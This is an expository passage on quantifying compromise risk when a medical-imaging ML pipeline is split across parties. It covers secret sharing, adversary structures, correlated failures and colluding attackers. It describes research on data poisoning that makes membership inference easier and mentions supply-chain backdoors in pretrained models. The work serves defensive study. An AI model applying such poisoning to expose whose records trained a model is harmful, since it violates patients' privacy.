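If reading the scans takes all three shares, the chance is 0.01³, or 0.0001%. A single server with the only copy would have a 1% risk, so full copies triple the risk and the two-share arrangement cuts it by a factor of more than 30. The two-share arrangement is safer than a single server whenever each server's chance of compromise is below 50%.

Extra secrecy can make the data easier to lose. If the hospital needs all three shares to recover its scans, the failure of any one server destroys them. If each server has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the hospital has a 3.0% chance of losing the scans that year, compared with 0.03% if any two shares are enough.

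These risks are for one year, but an attacker can keep a stolen share and wait to steal another. Over ten years, each server has a 9.6% chance of compromise, and the chance that at least two are compromised is 2.6%. That is almost nine times the 0.3% total for ten separate years at 0.03% each. The servers can prevent this increase by regularly replacing their shares with new ones for the same secret, because an old share cannot be combined with a new one to recover it.

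### Listing the groups that might cheat

A rule such as "any two of three" treats all parties alike, but some may be more likely to cheat than others, as Hirt (2001) notes in *Multi-party computation*. Two companies with the same owner, for example, might well cheat together. In *Player Simulation and General Adversary Structures in Perfect Multiparty Computation*, Hirt and Maurer (2000) replace the number in such a rule with an adversary structure, which is a list of all the groups that might be corrupt at the same time. The attacker may control any one group on the list, which also includes every smaller group within a listed group.

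The list determines whether the parties can compute together safely. Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer (1999), in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, give the conditions for protocols that stay secure whatever the attacker's computing power:

- If corrupt parties follow the protocol and only pool what they see, the parties can compute any function safely as long as no two groups on the list together include everyone.
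- If corrupt parties may also break the protocol, no three groups on the list may together include everyone. The two-group condition is enough here too if the parties have a channel on which everyone receives the same message, and if they accept a negligible chance of error.

When the list contains every group up to a certain size, these conditions become the usual limits of fewer than half and fewer than a third of the parties. Two groups that each contain fewer than half the parties can't together include all of them.

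An example with two hospitals shows why the two-group condition matters. Each hospital holds a 1 if it has treated a certain patient and a 0 if it hasn't. They want to learn only whether both have treated the patient. Either hospital might try to learn the other's number, so each is a group on the list, and together the two groups cover everyone. A hospital with a 0 already knows the answer is no, so it must learn nothing about the other's number.

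When both hospitals hold a 0, their messages must not let the first rule out that the second holds a 1, so the second could have sent the same messages with a 1. By the same argument, the first could also have sent its messages with a 1. The same exchange is therefore possible when both hold a 1. But then a hospital with a 1 can't tell from the messages whether the other has a 0 or a 1, so it can't work out the answer. Practical two-party protocols avoid this problem by relying on mathematical problems too hard for real attackers to solve.

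With more parties, a list of the groups that might collude can allow for larger collusions than a single limit on the number of corrupt parties. Suppose a hospital, a university, the developer and the cloud company each run a server, and corrupt parties only pool what they see. No two permitted groups may together include all four parties, so a uniform limit would allow just one corrupt party, since two pairs can cover all four. But the list could contain every pair from the hospital, the developer and the cloud company, plus the university alone. Any two of those pairs leave out the university, and any one pair together with the university leaves out one of the other parties.

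The parties could not add the group of all three to the list, because that group and the university together include everyone. They would first have to remove the university, which means trusting it completely. As Hirt explains in his thesis, tolerating some larger collusions means giving up protection against some smaller ones.

Such lists get long. With 20 parties, "up to nine may be corrupt" covers 167,960 different groups of nine. Hirt (2016) shows in *Compact Adversary Structures* that some lists require protocols whose length grows exponentially with the number of parties. He suggests starting from "fewer than half" and listing only the larger groups that the protocol must also tolerate. The protocol's length then depends on the number of exceptions, which may be small if only a few parties have close ties.

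### Shared software and shared hosts

The low probabilities for the three servers depend on the servers failing independently. If all three run on machines rented from one cloud company, the group of all three belongs on the list, and that group alone covers everyone. Running the same flawed program on every server has a similar effect.

*Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), which deals with two layers of protection for an encryption key, includes a formula for this problem. Let c be the chance that a shared cause defeats both layers, and let a and b be the chances that each fails for reasons of its own. Both layers then fail with probability

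c + (1 − c)ab

If a and b are 1%, independent failures defeat both layers only 0.01% of the time. A shared cause with a chance of just 0.1% raises the total to 0.11%, or 11 times as much. The same reasoning applies to the three servers:

| Servers an attacker needs | Risk per year if independent | Risk with a 0.1% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Any two | 0.03% | 0.13% |
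| All three | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

When a shared cause can compromise all the servers at once, requiring all three shares is only slightly safer than requiring two. Even ten servers could not bring the risk below 0.1%. Running different software on machines from different companies would help more. This setup costs more to maintain, and each extra program has its own flaws, but a single flaw would compromise only one server.

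Models can share flaws as well. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) considers groups of language models that vote on whether to approve an action. Models from the same family, or with the same prompt or reference documents, can all make the same mistake. Even models from different families may have learned from the same pretraining sources, so a simple majority vote is less reliable than it looks.

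A company that wants to spread trust over several servers has a more basic problem, because it is only one party. Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, propose that such a company use secure hardware and an append-only log so that the public can audit the set-up. This seems better than running three ordinary servers under one administrator. But if every server uses chips from the same maker, an attack on those chips could compromise them all.

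### Attackers who help one another

Parties may also cooperate on purpose. Duddu and colleagues study collusion in which one attacker's results make another's attack more effective. One motive is to share costs. For example, someone searching for an input that fools a model may send many queries and discard answers that a model thief could use.

Duddu and colleagues propose a guideline for predicting which attacks can make other attacks easier. For each attack, they list the conditions it changes and the conditions that make it easier or harder. If one attack strengthens a condition that helps another, the attackers have a reason to collude. For example, poisoning can add unusual records to the training data. Models tend to memorise such records, which makes membership inference easier. But a model also learns rare cases poorly, and a copy of it is likely to do even worse on them, so the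 guideline predicts that poisoning hinders model theft. The guideline can't be used for two attacks that have no condition in common.

The researchers used the guideline to explain earlier work. They found 28 papers in which poisoning helped a later attack on the finished model, and 12 in which one attack on the finished model helped another. They then tested five combinations that nobody had studied:

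| First attack | Second attack | Result without the first attack | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Copying a classifier for 100 kinds of images | Copy 56.1% accurate | 34.8% |
| Copying the model | Telling whether a group made up 45% or 55% of the training photos (CelebA) | 70% correct | 99% |
| Reconstructing training records | Telling whether one sex made up 50% or 90% of the training photos (CelebA) | 63.4% correct | 87.7% |
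| Reconstructing training records | Inferring a person's sex (CelebA) | AUC of 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Reconstructing training records | Membership inference at 1% false positives | 1.5% of members found | 3.5% at best |

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The attack that infers the make-up of a training set again uses stand-in models trained on data with known proportions. Stand-ins copied from the target resemble it more closely than those trained independently. The 70% figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points over five runs, but the improvement is too large to be chance. A copy with a different network design from the target's still gave 98%.

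All five results agreed with the guideline, but four of them are weak evidence for it. The guideline predicts that collusion helps in 36 of the 37 pairs of attacks in the researchers' tables, so it will usually be right if collusion is generally useful.

The exception, poisoning followed by model theft, is a harder test, and its result is less clear. The poison cut the original model's accuracy on 100 kinds of images from 62.2% to 33.7%, so the thief was copying a much worse model. Copying also got harder, as the share of answers on which the copy agreed with the original fell from 66.6% to 40.1%. The paper's text gives poisoning rates of 0.05% to 0.2%, but its results table gives 5% to 20%. The large drop in accuracy makes the higher rates more plausible.

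Some of these combinations need only one party. A clinic that can query the tumour model could copy it and then estimate the make-up of the training data by itself. It couldn't reconstruct records with the method from the experiments, because that method used gradients, which a clinic can't see. But if a server in federated learning shares the records it has reconstructed, the clinic can attack the remaining records more effectively.

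Duddu and colleagues also point out that a sufficiently powerful attacker doesn't need help. For example, the cloud company already has the model's parameters, so it would gain nothing from a stolen copy. Collusion matters most among parties with little access, because dividing the work would otherwise have limited the damage they could do.

### Poison that reveals other people's records

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Truth Serum* that a data supplier can add poison that helps a result receiver find out whose records are in the training data. A simple example is a classifier that labels a new scan by majority vote among the three most similar training scans. Suppose an attacker has a patient's scan, correctly labelled "tumour", and wants to know whether it is in the training data. The attacker adds an exact copy labelled "tumour", an exact copy labelled "no tumour", and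 a slightly altered copy labelled "no tumour". When the attacker then submits the scan, the classifier returns "tumour" if the patient's record is in the training data, because the record and the two exact copies are the closest matches, and "no tumour" if it isn't, because the altered copy becomes the third match.

| Is the patient's scan in the training data? | Labels of the three nearest scans | Answer |
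|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original: tumour. Exact copies: tumour, no tumour | Tumour |
| No | Exact copies: tumour, no tumour. Altered copy: no tumour | No tumour |

The attacker then submits the scan, and the answer reveals whether the original was there.

Neural networks don't take such a vote, but adding several copies with the same wrong label has a similar effect. The model becomes unsure about the scan, so one correctly labelled original makes more difference. Correctly labelled copies would not help, because the model would be confident whether or not the original was present. For one picture of a ship, the unpoisoned model's confidence in the right label was at least 99.98% whether or not the picture was in the training data. With 16 mislabelled copies, that confidence reached 28.5% when the original was in the training data and never exceeded 2.4% when it wasn't.

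On CIFAR-10, eight mislabelled copies, about 0.03% of the training data, raised the share of members that the attack found from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the attacker initially sees about a one in 1,000 chance that a record is in the data, a positive result raises that to about 37% with the poison and 6.5% without it.

Four mislabelled copies made the safest records vulnerable, raising the attack's success rate from 0.1% to 43% among the 5% of images that had been hardest to detect. The attacker could also now get good results without reference models, and a similar image often worked in place of the exact one. In a text experiment, 64 poisoned sentences cut the typical number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230.

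In the hospital example, one clinic could try this alone by sending false corrections for a patient's scan and then querying the retrained model.

Multi-party computation stops neither this attack nor a backdoor. Tramèr and colleagues tested two parties that each contributed 12,500 images. When the malicious party gave all of its images the same label, the false-positive rate of an attack set to find half of the other party's records fell from 24% to 3%. Anyone who inspected the malicious party's data would notice the identical labels at once, but multi-party computation prevents others from seeing that data.

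The researchers therefore question the value of these protocols' privacy guarantees when participants choose their own data. The protocols still offer some protection, because they keep the raw records off any single server. Differential privacy would limit the attack, because its guarantee also holds for poisoned datasets. A simpler defence, capping each record's loss, weakened the attack on single records. But a moderate cap did not stop the attack on all of the other party's records, and a very strict one reduced the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

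### Would one firm be safer?

The comparisons with an in-house pipeline all assume that a single firm has the same 1% chance of being compromised as any other party. But a firm that does everything itself also has labellers, system administrators and software suppliers. If each of 20 teams inside it had a 1% chance of being compromised, and any one of them could do the damage, the total would again be 18.2%, so bringing the work into one company would not change the risk.

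A firm can supervise its own staff more closely than a contractor's, and an outside company may have its own commercial reasons to want the data. But an intruder can often move more easily between teams that share accounts and networks than between separate companies. There is no general answer to which effect is larger.

Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that the share of breaches involving a third party doubled from 15% to 30% in Verizon's annual survey. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) puts the share at 48% in the next edition. Bringing all the work in-house would not prevent the other 52%. It would not prevent all of the 48% either, because the firm would still use outside software, such as the library through which hackers reached Mercor. These figures are shares of known breaches, so they don't show whether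 divided pipelines suffer more breaches than undivided ones.

Combining everything in one firm also concentrates the damage. The next table keeps the 1% risk per party and compares three ways of handling the ten hospitals' scans. It leaves out what an attacker could infer from a model or its updates.

| Arrangement | Chance per year that at least one hospital's scans leak | Chance that all ten leak | Average number of hospitals affected |
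|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns the hospitals and does everything | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Ten separate hospitals keep their scans at home | 9.6% | About 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1 |
| The pipeline in the example, with four outside parties | 13.1% | 3.9% | 0.49 |

The single company and the ten separate hospitals have the same average loss, but the company loses either nothing or everything. Leaks from separate hospitals are more frequent and much smaller. The example pipeline has a higher average loss than either, because it combines ten places where one hospital's scans can leak with four where every hospital's scans can leak.

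A patient may also distrust the single firm. The firm can read every scan without anyone's help, so a low risk of break-ins does not protect the patient from it. Splitting the scans into secret shares among independent servers protects the patient in this case.

### Divisions that add attackers and divisions that remove them

Dividing the work adds attackers when a new party gets a usable copy of something secret or can corrupt the model alone. It removes them when no party can do the harm without help. Many arrangements do one of these for secrecy and the other for the model's integrity:

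| Division | Who can read the scans | Who can corrupt the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sending scans to an outside labeller, developer and host | More parties, since each gets a copy | More parties, since each can change the data or the training |
| Federated learning | Fewer parties directly, though updates can leak | More parties, since each hospital also changes parameters |
| Multi-party computation on three servers | No server alone | Any hospital that submits poisoned data |
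| A trusted execution environment | Chip makers become possible attackers in place of the host's administrators | The same change, and hospitals can still submit poison |
| Repeating the training on several clouds | More parties, since each cloud gets the scans | Fewer parties, since a lone dishonest cloud stands out |

Protecting both is possible but demanding. Chaudhari and colleagues' voting system, SafeNet, is meant to withstand an attacker who controls some data owners and some servers at the same time.

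If that attacker needed ten of the 20 owners to win the vote, and each owner had an independent 1% chance of being compromised each year, the annual risk would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, compared with 18.2% when one owner is enough. But if all the owners start from the same pretrained model, a 0.1% chance that the supplier has planted a backdoor in it would be hundreds of billions of times greater than the risk of ten owners being compromised.
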